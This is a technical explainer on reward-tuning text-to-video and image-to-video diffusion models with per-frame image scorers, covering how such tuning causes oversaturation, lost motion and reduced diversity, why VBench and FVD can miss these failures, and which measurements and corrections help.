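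The visual flaws also differed by reward. The HPS model produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours that became unrealistically saturated. The detector and ORM models produced simple scenes built around a central object, which was often duplicated or misshapen. But distorted and fused objects appeared under every reward, including HPS.

A separate test by Hong and colleagues suggests why. They built 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible structural faults. Counting ties as half, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53% and the LAION predictor in 42%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so HPS's result is indistinguishable from guessing. The LAION predictor scored the faulty image higher more often than the clean one.

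HPS training made the pictures worse overall for some starting models but not for others. The table shows scores from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images.

| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
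| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Every reward helped the small model because it had so much room to improve. On the larger 7B model, HPS raised the aesthetic grade by 0.10 but lowered realism by 0.07. Hong and colleagues also report in the supplement that HPS training slightly lowered faithfulness for both model sizes on a third benchmark, EvalAlign. Current video models are probably closer to the 7B model, since they already produce decent frames before reward tuning.

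The aesthetic grade from GPT-4o rose along with the oversaturation, so such a grade is a poor check for oversaturation. When the team added a reward that penalises visible faults to the HPS run on the 7B model, realism rose to 0.661 and the aesthetic grade fell to 0.582. The team attributes the lower aesthetic grades that come with this reward to less exaggerated colour.

### PickScore on Wan2.1

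The best-documented case on video is a baseline in *Diffusion-DRF*. The paper introduces its own reward, but for comparison it also tunes Wan2.1-1.3B on PickScore and on VideoAlign, a video-level reward model trained on human preferences between generated clips. All runs used about 5,000 captions, and the evaluation used VBench-2.0, the successor to VBench. VBench-2.0 has 1,013 prompts and groups 18 measures into five axes, which are averaged with equal weight to give the overall score. Diversity belongs to the creativity axis, and motion rationality to common sense.

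| VBench-2.0 | Base model | PickScore | VideoAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 52.99 | 49.62 | 53.55 |
| Creativity | 53.79 | 35.97 | 49.64 |
| Common sense | 55.52 | 55.23 | 56.09 |
| Controllability | 26.59 | 23.88 | 26.32 |
| Human fidelity | 80.65 | 81.89 | 81.43 |
| Physics | 48.40 | 51.13 | 54.26 |
| *Diversity* | 58.6 | 29.5 | 52.4 |
| *Motion rationality* | 37.36 | 36.78 | 37.93 |
| *Camera motion* | 20.68 | 22.84 | 23.15 |

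The overall score fell by 3.4 points. The loss in creativity alone took off 3.6, and the changes on the other four axes nearly cancelled out. The gain in physics is not very reassuring, because it comes with a jump in one component, the behaviour of materials, which rose by 29 points or more under every tuning method in the comparison, including those that made the model worse overall.

Training on PickScore halved diversity, a measure of how much samples differ from one another. As the paper acknowledges, diversity doesn't measure style directly, so the drop could reflect a shared palette, composition or subject. The example clips suggest a shared style, since they show stylisation that the prompts hadn't requested. In a smaller test, training on a single prompt for 100 steps with either PickScore or VideoAlign heavily shifted the style or distorted the video, and the clip still didn't match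 the prompt.

The motion scores hardly changed, with motion rationality falling by half a point and camera motion rising by two. This run is therefore evidence of a narrower style but not of temporal collapse, although neither measure tracks flicker or the amount of movement. The paper doesn't state how many of the 49 frames PickScore scored, or how the scores were combined. If it scored only one fixed frame, freezing the clip would not have raised the score, which would help to explain why the motion scores hardly changed.

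The figures for each method come from its best checkpoint. PickScore's best was still well below the base model, and its training curve dropped early and fell much lower as training continued. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image models, argues that early stopping halts training before the collapse but doesn't remove the cause. On Wan2.1, early stopping could only have limited the decline, since the team found no checkpoint where PickScore had helped.

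These results come from single runs. Three repeats of the paper's own method varied by about 0.26 points, so if PickScore's runs vary about as much, its drop is far too large to be noise.

### Video-level rewards decline too

VideoAlign scores the whole clip, yet its run followed the same course more slowly. The overall score rose to 53.55 at step 500, about half a point above the base model, and then gradually declined. Even at the best checkpoint, creativity and diversity were lower than before tuning. Ignoring frame order therefore can't be the only cause of over-optimisation, because it also happened with a reward that takes frame order into account.

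*Diffusion-DRF* suggests that turning a general model into a narrow reward predictor weakens its understanding of video, but some of the paper's own results don't fit this explanation. One variant used an untouched vision-language model as the reward and asked it a single yes-or-no question about whether the clip matched the prompt. That run was also unstable. Another variant asked the same untouched model only about physical plausibility. Creativity fell to 37.04, almost as low as with PickScore, although the reward had nothing to do with aesthetic taste. A narrow objective seems to be enough to reduce a model's variety, whatever the objective is. Even the full method, which asks about prompt match, visual quality and physics, collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

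How long a run lasts depends heavily on the set-up. InstructVideo's team stopped training at 20,000 steps to avoid a decline, while VideoAlign peaked after 500 steps on Wan2.1. Learning rate, batch size and reward strength all differ between these runs, so a safe step count in one paper does not predict a safe count in another.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, trace part of the problem to how video reward models are trained. The usual loss pushes the score of a preferred clip above that of a rejected one but doesn't limit how much scores can differ among good clips. The reward model can therefore give a few good clips very high scores because of an incidental feature, such as a certain orange light. Clips with that feature form a spike in the reward, and a generator in training converges on it. This would explain both the exploit and the loss of variety, since all the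 clips move toward the same few features. Image scorers like HPSv2 and PickScore learn from comparisons in much the same way, so the explanation probably applies to them too.

### When the reward is one number

In the VADER comparison, the policy-gradient method DDPO learns from one number per clip, while backpropagation can supply up to 22 million for a 49-frame clip at 512 by 288 pixels. DDPO barely raised the reward, so it had little chance to degrade the images.

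Since 2025, many teams have used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on its use in generation models since mid-2025. Most of the generators involved learn by flow matching, which trains the network to predict a velocity that carries noise to a clean sample. One round of training works like this:

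1. Add a little random noise during sampling, so that the same prompt leads to different clips.
2. Generate a group of $G$ clips for one prompt and score each finished clip, which gives rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations.
4. Change the weights so that the denoising steps behind above-average clips become more probable, and those behind below-average clips less so.

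The advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The basic version gives every denoising step the same advantage, however much or little that step contributed to the score. Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) shows that the method still amounts to a rough gradient. If $\epsilon$ is the noise added at a step and $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, then up to a constant and a sign,

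$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial v_\theta}\;\propto\;\hat A\,\epsilon$$

If the added noise happens to make a clip's colours slightly warmer and the clip scores above its group's average, the update makes warmer clips a little more likely. No gradient passes through the scorer or the decoder, so the update carries no information about which pixels raised the score.

Hong and colleagues' HPS runs used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the scorer's gradient, and the videos still became oversaturated. They recount an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to that gradient. This is plausible for fine pixel patterns that only a gradient could find. But a random search can probably exploit overall colour and contrast easily, because clips in almost any group differ in them a little and the score responds to them for almost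 any prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds another problem. Four clips with rewards of 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four clips with rewards of 5.30, 5.31, 5.32 and 5.33 have the same advantages, although their scores are nearly identical. As training makes the clips in a group more alike, tiny score differences, which may reflect slightly more contrast or just scorer error, still produce full-strength updates. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) identify this saturation within groups as one of two recurring ways in which the score stops tracking video quality.

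Meituan's team reduced the effect by dividing by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. If the largest is 0.22, as in the first group above, the advantages in the nearly tied group shrink to between −0.07 and 0.07.

GRPO is also slow, because each update needs a group of clips. In the *Diffusion-DRF* experiments, a GRPO step took 75 seconds, compared with 22.5 seconds for backpropagating through VideoAlign on the same hardware.

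### HPSv3 on video under GRPO

The most detailed recent reports of image scorers on video concern HPSv3, used with GRPO. Meituan's team tuned LongCat-Video, a model with 13.6 billion parameters, and used HPSv3 in two forms:

- **Visual quality.** The reward is the mean score over all frames, computed with the fixed prompt "A high-quality image" in place of the real one.
- **Match with the caption.** The reward uses the actual caption and counts only the best-scoring 30% of frames. A clip therefore doesn't lose reward because its opening frames come before the event in the caption.

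When HPSv3 was the only reward, the clips drifted toward stillness. The team countered this with a separate reward for motion, but the video-level model behind it gave higher scores to particular colours. They therefore trained and ran it on greyscale video so that it could respond only to movement. A reward that scores the whole clip can thus still shift the palette, which is easy to overlook when the reward is called "motion quality".

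Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TAGRPO*, tuned two recent open models, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, for image-to-video generation, in which the user supplies the first frame. They averaged HPSv3 scores over two frames per second. They see fewer distortions in their example clips than in the base models' clips. They train only the early, noisy sampling steps, which truncated backpropagation leaves out. Pushing for more vivid pictures at that stage could change the exposure of the whole clip, and in image-to-video this would presumably show as a drift away from the user's picture.

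The published numbers show how far the score moved:

| HPSv3 score at 320p | Base model | DanceGRPO | TAGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.41 |
| Wan 2.2 | 3.63 | 3.70 | 4.29 |

DanceGRPO, an earlier way of applying GRPO to image and video models, lowered HunyuanVideo's score instead of raising it. TAGRPO adds a term that pulls each clip's denoising path toward that of the best-scoring clip in its group and away from that of the worst, and it raised the score on both models. The term could well reduce variety, since it pulls every clip in a group toward the same one, but the paper reports no measure of variety. Its tables contain only the two training rewards, HPSv3 and the video-level model Q-Save, so they show that the optimisation worked but not whether the videos improved. The 200 test items also came from the training data.

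Combining an image scorer with other rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Liang and colleagues describe shortcuts under combined rewards as the other recurring failure. Plausibly, training increases a weighted sum fastest through whichever component is easiest to raise, and when the sum includes an image scorer, the easiest way may be to change the colour. Hong and colleagues saw this when they combined HPS with the object detector: training remained biased toward HPS and the pictures stayed oversaturated.

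Hong and colleagues identified the oversaturation by looking at samples, and the tables from Wang and colleagues don't measure colour or brightness, so it's hard to say how far colour typically shifts. Measuring the shift takes little compute. A pixel's saturation is the gap between its largest and smallest colour values, divided by the largest. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 100 has a saturation of 0.50, and one with 230, 140 and 60 has 0.74. The trainer can generate clips from the base and tuned models with the same prompts and starting noise, then compare their average saturation across frames. For contrast, the trainer can compare the share of pixels at pure black or full brightness. Prompts for fog, overcast streets or black-and-white film are especially useful, because any added colour there must come from tuning against the scorer. For variety, the trainer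 can generate several clips per prompt from different noise and compare how much they differ before and after tuning.

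## Checking a tuned model for flicker, jitter and lost motion

The per-frame reward rises whether a model's clips are improving, flickering or freezing, so a trainer needs other measurements to tell these apart. Most papers use VBench and report its total score, which can also rise while almost all the movement disappears from the clips.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tuned the small version of Wan2.1 by weighting its ordinary training loss by each clip's reward. When the reward combined HPSv3 with VideoAlign's scores for prompt match and motion quality, the VBench total rose from 76.02 to 80.39, but dynamic degree, the percentage of clips with real movement, fell from 54.17 to 5.56. They generated one clip per prompt, and these percentages fit 72 clips, so 39 of the base model's clips contained real movement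 and only 4 of the tuned model's did. With VideoAlign alone, including its visual-quality score, dynamic degree was even lower, at 2.78, and the total fell to 71.04.

### Why the VBench total misleads

Dynamic degree has so little weight in the total that losing 48.6 points of it lowered the tuned model's total by only about 3 points. Aesthetic quality and imaging quality each make up about 12% of the total. Choi and colleagues' final model, which also had a reward for movement, scored 8.1 points higher in total than the base model, and 4.2 of those points came from these two dimensions. Training on a related image scorer tends to raise aesthetic quality whether or not the video improves, as it did for T2V-Turbo's students.

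A completely still clip also gets full marks for subject consistency, background consistency, temporal flickering and motion smoothness. Huang and colleagues kept these definitions in VBench++, the extended version of the benchmark. With the ranges and weights in VBench's scoring code, freezing every clip from Choi and colleagues' base model on one of its own frames would lower the quality part of the total only from 78.6 to about 78. The gains in those four dimensions would nearly cancel the complete loss of dynamic degree.

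The flickering score has a narrower problem because VBench computes it only on still clips. Huang and colleagues defend this choice with human comparisons of four models, which ranked almost the same for flicker on still, slightly moving and moving clips (correlations of about 99%). But those models were untuned. A reward-tuned model might flicker only where something moves, and a clip that shakes badly enough could count as moving and be excluded from the test.

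Dynamic degree has the opposite weakness, because it can count shaking as motion. It ignores direction, so an object that jumps 12 pixels left and right counts as much as one that travels 12 pixels per frame across the scene. Camera pans also count as motion. A clip can lose most of its movement without changing the score, as long as it still passes the threshold. Ding and colleagues trained directly on dynamic degree and got "noise flow" with an excellent score.

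Choi and colleagues added a reward that uses nearly the same flow measurement as dynamic degree, so their final model's rise in dynamic degree to 75.00 mostly shows that the optimisation worked. Over the same training, the flickering score fell from 98.95 to 97.25. This means that the average pixel change between neighbouring frames in still scenes rose from 1.05% to 2.75% of the brightness range. Sharper texture and small movements encouraged by the reward may each explain part of that rise.

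### Fréchet Video Distance

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A network called I3D, trained to recognise human actions, turns each clip into a list of 400 numbers. FVD then treats each set as a multivariate Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures the distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{FVD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

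The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated clips, and lower is better. FVD depends mainly on what the frames look like, even though its network takes in a whole clip, so it is a weaker check on motion than it appears. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) traces this to I3D's training. For example, only one action in its dataset involves a saxophone, so the network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the instrument without using the player's movement.

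"On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance" tested how strongly FVD favors frame quality over motion by damaging real videos in two ways. One set of copies had the same warp or blur on every frame, and the other had a different random warp or blur on each frame, which made the picture wobble. Frame quality was practically equal in the two sets, as measured by an image-only distance that differed by about 1% at most. FVD was only 3.6% to 35.7% higher for the wobbling copies across six datasets, and less than 19% higher on five of them.

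A second experiment comes closer to what an image scorer does to a video model. Ge and colleagues generated 16,384 clips per model, replaced each with its first frame repeated 16 times, and then picked 2,048 of these frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible. For DIGAN, an older video generator, trained on time-lapse films of the sky, the results were:

| Clips from DIGAN | FVD with I3D | FVD with VideoMAE features |
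|---|---|---|
| Moving, chosen at random | 157 | 175 |
| Frozen, chosen at random | 231 | 408 |
| Frozen, chosen to lower FVD | 116 | 363 |

Freezing raised FVD, more than tripling it in some other cases, so a completely still model would usually stand out. But choosing better frames lowered the FVD of frozen clips by 32% to 55% in all ten pairings of model and dataset, and here it left them with a better FVD than the moving clips. Tuning with an image scorer also trades motion for better frames, so the damage could easily fail to show up in FVD.

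The right-hand column uses VideoMAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned it on clips that look alike and differ mainly in their motion. With these features, selection lowered FVD by only 5% to 13%. The VideoMAE features also corrected a misleading result on 128-frame videos. A variant of the generator StyleGAN-V had visibly collapsed motion, but it scored a better FVD than the original with I3D features (173 against 191). With VideoMAE features, it scored far worse (617 against 333).

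*Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing FVD with JEDi, which uses features from the video network V-JEPA and a distance that doesn't assume the features are Gaussian. The I3D features used by FVD failed every test of that assumption. JEDi also needs fewer clips, which matters a lot when evaluating several checkpoints. On a dataset of human actions, it settled to within 5% of its final value after 700 clips, compared with 4,350 for FVD. The paper reports that JEDi's agreement with human ratings is 34% better on average.

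The newer features reduce the bias, but distance to real video is still an awkward measure for reward tuning. Reward tuning deliberately moves a model away from the look of ordinary web video, so a change in colour can raise the distance even without flicker. The distance alone doesn't show which one caused the rise. If V-JEPA was also the training reward, as in one of Prabhudesai and colleagues' runs, JEDi is not an independent check.

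### Measurements that respond to time

More useful checks follow the pixels of each clip. Write $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for an average over pixels $p$. The simplest check is the difference between neighbouring frames:

$$D=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big\langle|f_{k+1}(p)-f_k(p)|\big\rangle$$

$D$ measures flicker well in a still scene, but in a moving scene it also measures motion. It can therefore stay constant when flicker increases and motion decreases, or the reverse.

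Optical flow separates the two. A network such as RAFT estimates a vector $u_k(p)$ for every pixel, showing how far that point of the scene moves between frames $k$ and $k+1$. Averaging over the fastest 5% of pixels, the set $S_k$, captures small moving objects that a whole-frame average would dilute:

$$M=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big\langle\|u_k(p)\|\big\rangle_{p\in S_k}$$

Dynamic degree applies a threshold to $M$. A fall in $M$ is the most direct sign of lost motion. Subtracting each frame's median flow, as Choi and colleagues do in a reward for image-to-video generation, removes most of a camera pan and leaves the subject's own movement.

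The trainer can tell travel from shaking by following individual points through the clip with a point tracker such as CoTracker3. If a point moves by $d_k$ at step $k$, the ratio $\|\sum_k d_k\|/\sum_k\|d_k\|$ is the distance between its start and end divided by the length of its path. A point that moves 12 pixels per step in one direction for 15 steps covers 180 pixels and has a ratio of 1, while a point that jumps back and forth by 12 pixels at each step ends 12 pixels from its start and has a ratio of about 0.07. A waving hand also has a low ratio, so the ratio is only informative when compared with the base model's on the same prompt.

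Warping error uses the flow to check for flicker in moving scenes. It moves each pixel along its flow vector and compares the colour there with the original:

$$E=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big\langle|f_{k+1}(p+u_k(p))-f_k(p)|\big\rangle_{p\in V_k}$$

$V_k$ contains the pixels visible in both frames. If the whole picture merely shifts, $E$ is close to zero. If fur shimmers or a wall changes shade while the camera moves, $E$ rises. For small movements, the quantity inside the bars is approximately

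$$f_{k+1}(p)-f_k(p)+u_k(p)\cdot\nabla f_k(p)$$

which is the change in brightness that the motion fails to explain. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, feed this residual to a network that learns to tell real videos from generated ones. They warn against simply minimising it, because in their trials that led to blurry and static video. Real footage has a residual too, from changing light and sensor noise. A lower warping error is therefore not always better, and real clips or the base model's clips should set the expected level.

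Slow colour changes need a separate check, since a small shift at each step barely affects $E$. Let $s_k$ be the mean saturation of frame $k$. The drift over the clip is $s_N-s_1$, and the frame-to-frame jitter is the average of $|s_{k+1}-s_k|$. A clip whose saturation climbs evenly from 0.40 to 0.55 over 16 frames has a drift of 0.15 and a jitter of 0.01. One that alternates between 0.40 and 0.44 has a jitter of 0.04 and a drift of at most 0.04. The same two measures work for mean brightness.

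Drift matters most in image-to-video generation, because the user has supplied the correct colours in the first frame. *Video Consistency Distance* (Aoshima, Shinohara and Park, 2025) shows a clip from the open model Open-Sora, tuned on the LAION aesthetic predictor, in which the style moves visibly away from that frame. The paper's measure compares each frame with the first using the frequency content of image features, so it also covers changes in shapes and edges. It gives later frames less weight to leave room for motion, but drift is largest at the end, so someone using it only to check a model should probably weight all frames equally.

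| Measure | Symptom it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frame difference $D$ | Flicker in still scenes | Flicker that replaces motion |
| Flow of the fastest pixels $M$ | Lost motion | Shaking, which counts as motion |
| Start-to-end distance over path length | Shaking and twitching | Flicker of colour or texture |
| Warping error $E$ | Flicker in moving scenes | Slow drift, and smooth but impossible motion |
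| Drift of mean saturation and brightness | Gradual colour change | Local flicker that averages out over the frame |

A frozen clip has zero frame difference, flow, warping error and drift. Zero is a bad result only for flow, so the other three should always be reported with it. Sharpness also complicates $D$ and $E$, because small errors in the flow have a larger effect when tuning adds fine texture. Blurring both models' clips by the same amount before measuring reduces this effect but hides the finest flicker.

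### Shuffled and frozen copies

Before trusting a metric, the trainer can test it on altered copies of the base model's clips. A metric for temporal quality should give a clearly worse score when the frames are shuffled, and a metric for motion should fall when every frame is replaced with a copy of the same one.

Passing the shuffle test isn't enough. Ge and colleagues point out that generated videos rarely have frames in the wrong order, so shuffling is a crude form of damage. A harder test, based on their experiment, applies the same slight colour shift or warp to every frame of one copy and a different one to each frame of another, then checks whether the metric scores the two copies differently.

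Shuffling a clip's frames also helps distinguish movement from flicker in the tuned model's output. If the difference between two frames grows in proportion to the time between them, as in smooth, steady motion, shuffling a 16-frame clip multiplies $D$ by 17/3, or about 5.7, because two different frames chosen at random from $N$ are on average $(N+1)/3$ positions apart. If the differences are random flicker around a still picture, shuffling leaves $D$ unchanged on average, a factor of 1. Real clips usually fall in between, because differences level off as frames get further apart. If $D$ is the same before and after tuning but this factor has dropped towards 1, flicker has probably replaced movement.

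### A checking protocol

1. **Fix the prompts and the starting noise before training.** Use prompts that are absent from training, including some that require strong movement and some for still scenes. Generate the base and tuned clips from the same starting noise, with several noise samples per prompt.
2. **Run the base model at the settings people actually use.** The choice can reverse the conclusion, as the next paragraph shows.
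3. **Save checkpoints throughout training,** closely spaced at the start, because some runs peak within a few hundred steps.
4. **Plot the image score next to the other measures.** At each checkpoint, record the per-frame score, $M$, $E$, colour drift and a measure of how much clips for the same prompt differ. Diversity needs its own curve: under PickScore on Wan2.1 it halved while the motion scores barely changed.
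5. **Test the metrics** on shuffled and frozen copies.
6. **Include a run with the reward weight set to zero** if training also uses real videos or distillation. Ye and colleagues describe image-to-video models that lose motion in ordinary fine-tuning on real clips, with no reward involved.
7. **Ask people** about motion and appearance separately.

In Choi and colleagues' results, the measured effect of tuning depends on whether the base model is sampled with classifier-free guidance. Their tuned Wan2.1, sampled without guidance, has a VBench total of 84.13. The base model's total is 76.02 without guidance and 83.10 with it, so the gain is either 8.1 points or 1.0. On SkyReels, an image-to-video model, the base has a dynamic degree of 64.63 without guidance and 47.97 with it. A version tuned by another method, DiffusionNFT, has 47.56, so the loss is either 17.1 points or 0.4.

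The number of clips limits how small a change these checks can detect. If the 72 clips are independent, a dynamic degree near 50 has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 8. The drop to 5.56 is far larger than that. The rise from 54.17 to 55.56 that Choi and colleagues list for FlowGRPO is a difference of one clip.

For the human comparison, each rater should see two clips for the same prompt, in random left-right order and without knowing which model made which. Ye and colleagues think human feedback is poorly suited to judging subtle physical motion at scale, and note that preference labels tend to favour the look of the frames. Simple, separate questions should help: which subject moves more, which movement looks more natural, and which clip flickers. The amount and naturalness of movement need separate questions because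 a nearly still clip can look natural. Raters can judge appearance from one still frame per clip, so that motion doesn't affect the answer. Detecting a true 60–40 preference four times out of five takes about 200 independent judgements per question.

### A constructed example

The figures below are hypothetical. They describe a model tuned on HPSv2, with 300 test clips at each of four saved checkpoints. Frame difference and warping error are in brightness levels from 0 to 255, flow is in pixels per frame, and diversity is relative to the base model.

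| Constructed figures | Base model | Step 250 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPSv2 score | 0.250 | 0.262 | 0.274 | 0.288 | 0.301 |
| Frame difference $D$ | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Flow of the fastest pixels $M$ | 14.0 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Warping error $E$ | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Diversity | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Before training, the trainer generated two sets of clips from the base model with different starting noise and found that flow and warping error differed by less than 5% between them. The trainer therefore allowed flow and diversity to fall, and warping error to rise, by at most 10%.

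The image score rises at every checkpoint, so it gives no reason to stop training. The checkpoints at steps 250 and 500 are within all the limits. By step 1,000, flow has fallen by 35% and warping error has risen by 57%, so the clips move less and flicker more. The frame difference barely changes because the two effects cancel. At step 2,000, warping error is the lowest in the table because the clips have almost stopped moving, with a flow of 2.8 pixels. A trainer who looked at warping error alone would choose this checkpoint, which is the worst model.

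The trainer should keep the checkpoint from step 500, which has a little under half of the total gain in HPSv2 score. If that gain is too small, the run is worth repeating with more checkpoints between steps 500 and 1,000, since the damage began in that interval.

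## Choosing a correction

Keeping the checkpoint from step 500, as in the constructed example, is the smallest correction because it leaves the reward unchanged. Larger corrections add a term to the reward, reduce the image scorer's weight in it, or replace the scorer with a model that takes the whole clip as input. The resources required increase roughly in that order, and none of these options fixes every failure.

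### Restraining the image scorer

Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and the measurements described above. Yuan and colleagues used it when fine-tuning a video model with HPSv2. Early stopping can help only if the model improves before it deteriorates, and Wan2.1 never showed that initial improvement when fine-tuned with PickScore.

A trainer who has only the final LoRA adapter can scale it down instead, as Clark and colleagues did with image models. Testing five scaling factors requires generating five sets of clips but no further training. Results on images don't cover motion or flicker, so the trainer would have to measure both at each factor.

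A scaled adapter also differs from an early checkpoint. If a run sharpens texture in its first 500 steps and removes movement in the next 1,500, the checkpoint from step 500 has the sharper texture and most of the original movement. The final adapter at half strength contains half of every weight change, including the ones that removed the movement. When the damage comes late in training, the early checkpoint is probably the better choice.

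A penalty on distance from the base model acts throughout training, and it limits how far the model's predictions move. The KL penalty is hard to compute exactly for a diffusion model, so a common substitute is the squared gap between the two models' predictions for the same noisy clip:

$$L=-R+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-v_{\mathrm{base}}(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the predicted velocity and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each noisy clip needs an extra pass through the base model. With a LoRA, the trainer runs that pass by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need to keep a second copy of the base model in memory.

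Choi and colleagues tested such a penalty on Wan2.1. Their method sends no gradient through the reward. It generates a group of clips for each prompt, scores them, adds fresh noise to each finished clip, and trains the network with the loss

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\,\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{tgt}}\|^2+\beta\,\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{base}}\|^2\Big]$$

The target $v_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the velocity that leads back to the finished clip, and $r$ is positive for clips that score above their group's average and negative for the others. For a clip with $r=1$, the loss is lowest halfway between the target and the base prediction when $\beta=1$, and almost at the target when $\beta=0.01$. For a clip with $r=-0.5$, the loss pushes the prediction away from the target. With $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest at $2v_{\mathrm{base}}-v_{\mathrm{tgt}}$, the mirror image of the target across the base prediction.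 With $\beta=0$, the loss has no minimum, and only the other clips and a short training run limit how far the prediction moves.

The measured benefit was modest. Without a penalty, the VBench total was 84.37 and the semantic score was 76.29. A penalty pulling the model toward the base model sampled without classifier-free guidance gave a semantic score of 76.18. Using the guided base model instead raised the semantic score to 78.88, but the total fell to 84.17. HPSv3 supplied only part of the reward in these runs, so they don't show whether a penalty could limit exploitation of an image scorer that supplies all of it.

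Staying close to the base model doesn't guarantee that a tuned model keeps its motion either. On the image-to-video model SkyReels, Choi and colleagues also ran RAM, whose update is equivalent to theirs with $\beta=1$ and the frozen base model as the reference. Dynamic degree was 64.63 for the base model without guidance. With the same rewards, it was 72.36 after tuning without a penalty and 51.22 after tuning with RAM. The reward favoured movement here, and the penalty may have blocked some of the gain, but that doesn't explain a score below the base model's.

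### Adding a term that compares frames

In image-to-video generation, the user's picture fixes what the clip should look like. Aoshima and colleagues argue that an appearance reward pulls the clip away from that picture, because raising a frame's aesthetic score is a different goal from keeping the frame faithful. In their preliminary runs, tuning with each of the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPS produced frames drastically different from the picture. They show this only with example clips and left the three rewards out of their quantitative comparison.

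Their alternative, Video Consistency Distance (VCD), measures how far a generated frame has moved away from the user's picture while trying to tolerate ordinary movement. It works as follows:

1. Pass the picture and one randomly chosen frame through five layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, to get feature maps.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the feature maps. This gives amplitudes, which mostly reflect overall properties such as colour and lighting, and phases, which mostly reflect local structure such as edges and shapes.
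3. Compare the two images' amplitudes with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one collection must move to match the other. Do the same for the phases.
4. Add the two distances and multiply by a weight that shrinks over the clip.

For frame $i$ of $N$, with the picture as frame 1,

$$\mathrm{VCD}(x_1,x_i)=\frac{N-i+1}{N}\Big(W(A_1,A_i)+W(P_1,P_i)\Big)$$

where $A$ and $P$ are the collections of amplitudes and phases. Training minimises this quantity.

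The Wasserstein distance ignores where in the image each value occurs. If one image has the values 1, 3 and 8 and the other has 8, 1 and 3, their distance is zero, while the sum of squared differences, position by position, is 78. This tolerance made a large difference to how much motion remained after tuning. VCD lowered Open-Sora's dynamic degree from 26.59 to 17.56. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with a squared-error distance froze the videos completely, lowering the dynamic degree to 0.00. Applying the Wasserstein distance to the features without the Fourier transform lowered it to 2.11.

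The shrinking weight is meant to allow motion. In a 51-frame clip, it falls from 0.98 at frame 2 to 0.02 at the last frame. Removing it lowered four of the five scores from VideoScore, a model trained on human ratings, but slightly raised the fifth, for movement, from 2.69 to 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 4. In that test, the weight helped quality more than motion.

Aoshima and colleagues fine-tuned Open-Sora and the small image-to-video version of Wan2.1 with LoRA, using 100 examples from a video dataset and backpropagating through only the last denoising step. They compared against V-JEPA, the reward that VADER used for longer clips.

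| VBench-I2V score | Open-Sora | with V-JEPA | with VCD | Wan2.1 | with V-JEPA | with VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matches the picture | 94.25 | 92.81 | 95.22 | 97.94 | 97.93 | 98.20 |
| Subject consistency | 96.27 | 93.83 | 97.94 | 96.40 | 96.39 | 97.12 |
| Temporal flickering | 98.98 | 98.48 | 99.21 | 97.90 | 97.88 | 98.18 |
| Dynamic degree | 26.59 | 29.92 | 17.56 | 43.82 | 44.47 | 39.27 |
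| Aesthetic quality | 54.42 | 51.67 | 54.84 | 61.38 | 61.40 | 61.55 |

VCD improved every consistency score on both models. V-JEPA made Open-Sora's clips less consistent and left Wan2.1 almost unchanged, which suggests that the V-JEPA reward hardly trained Wan2.1. VCD's gains are partly expected, since a score for matching the first frame rises when training pulls every frame toward it. The paper's claim that VCD does not degrade other performance is hard to reconcile with Open-Sora losing a third of its dynamic degree. The drop on Wan2.1 is smaller, and the confidence intervals overlap.

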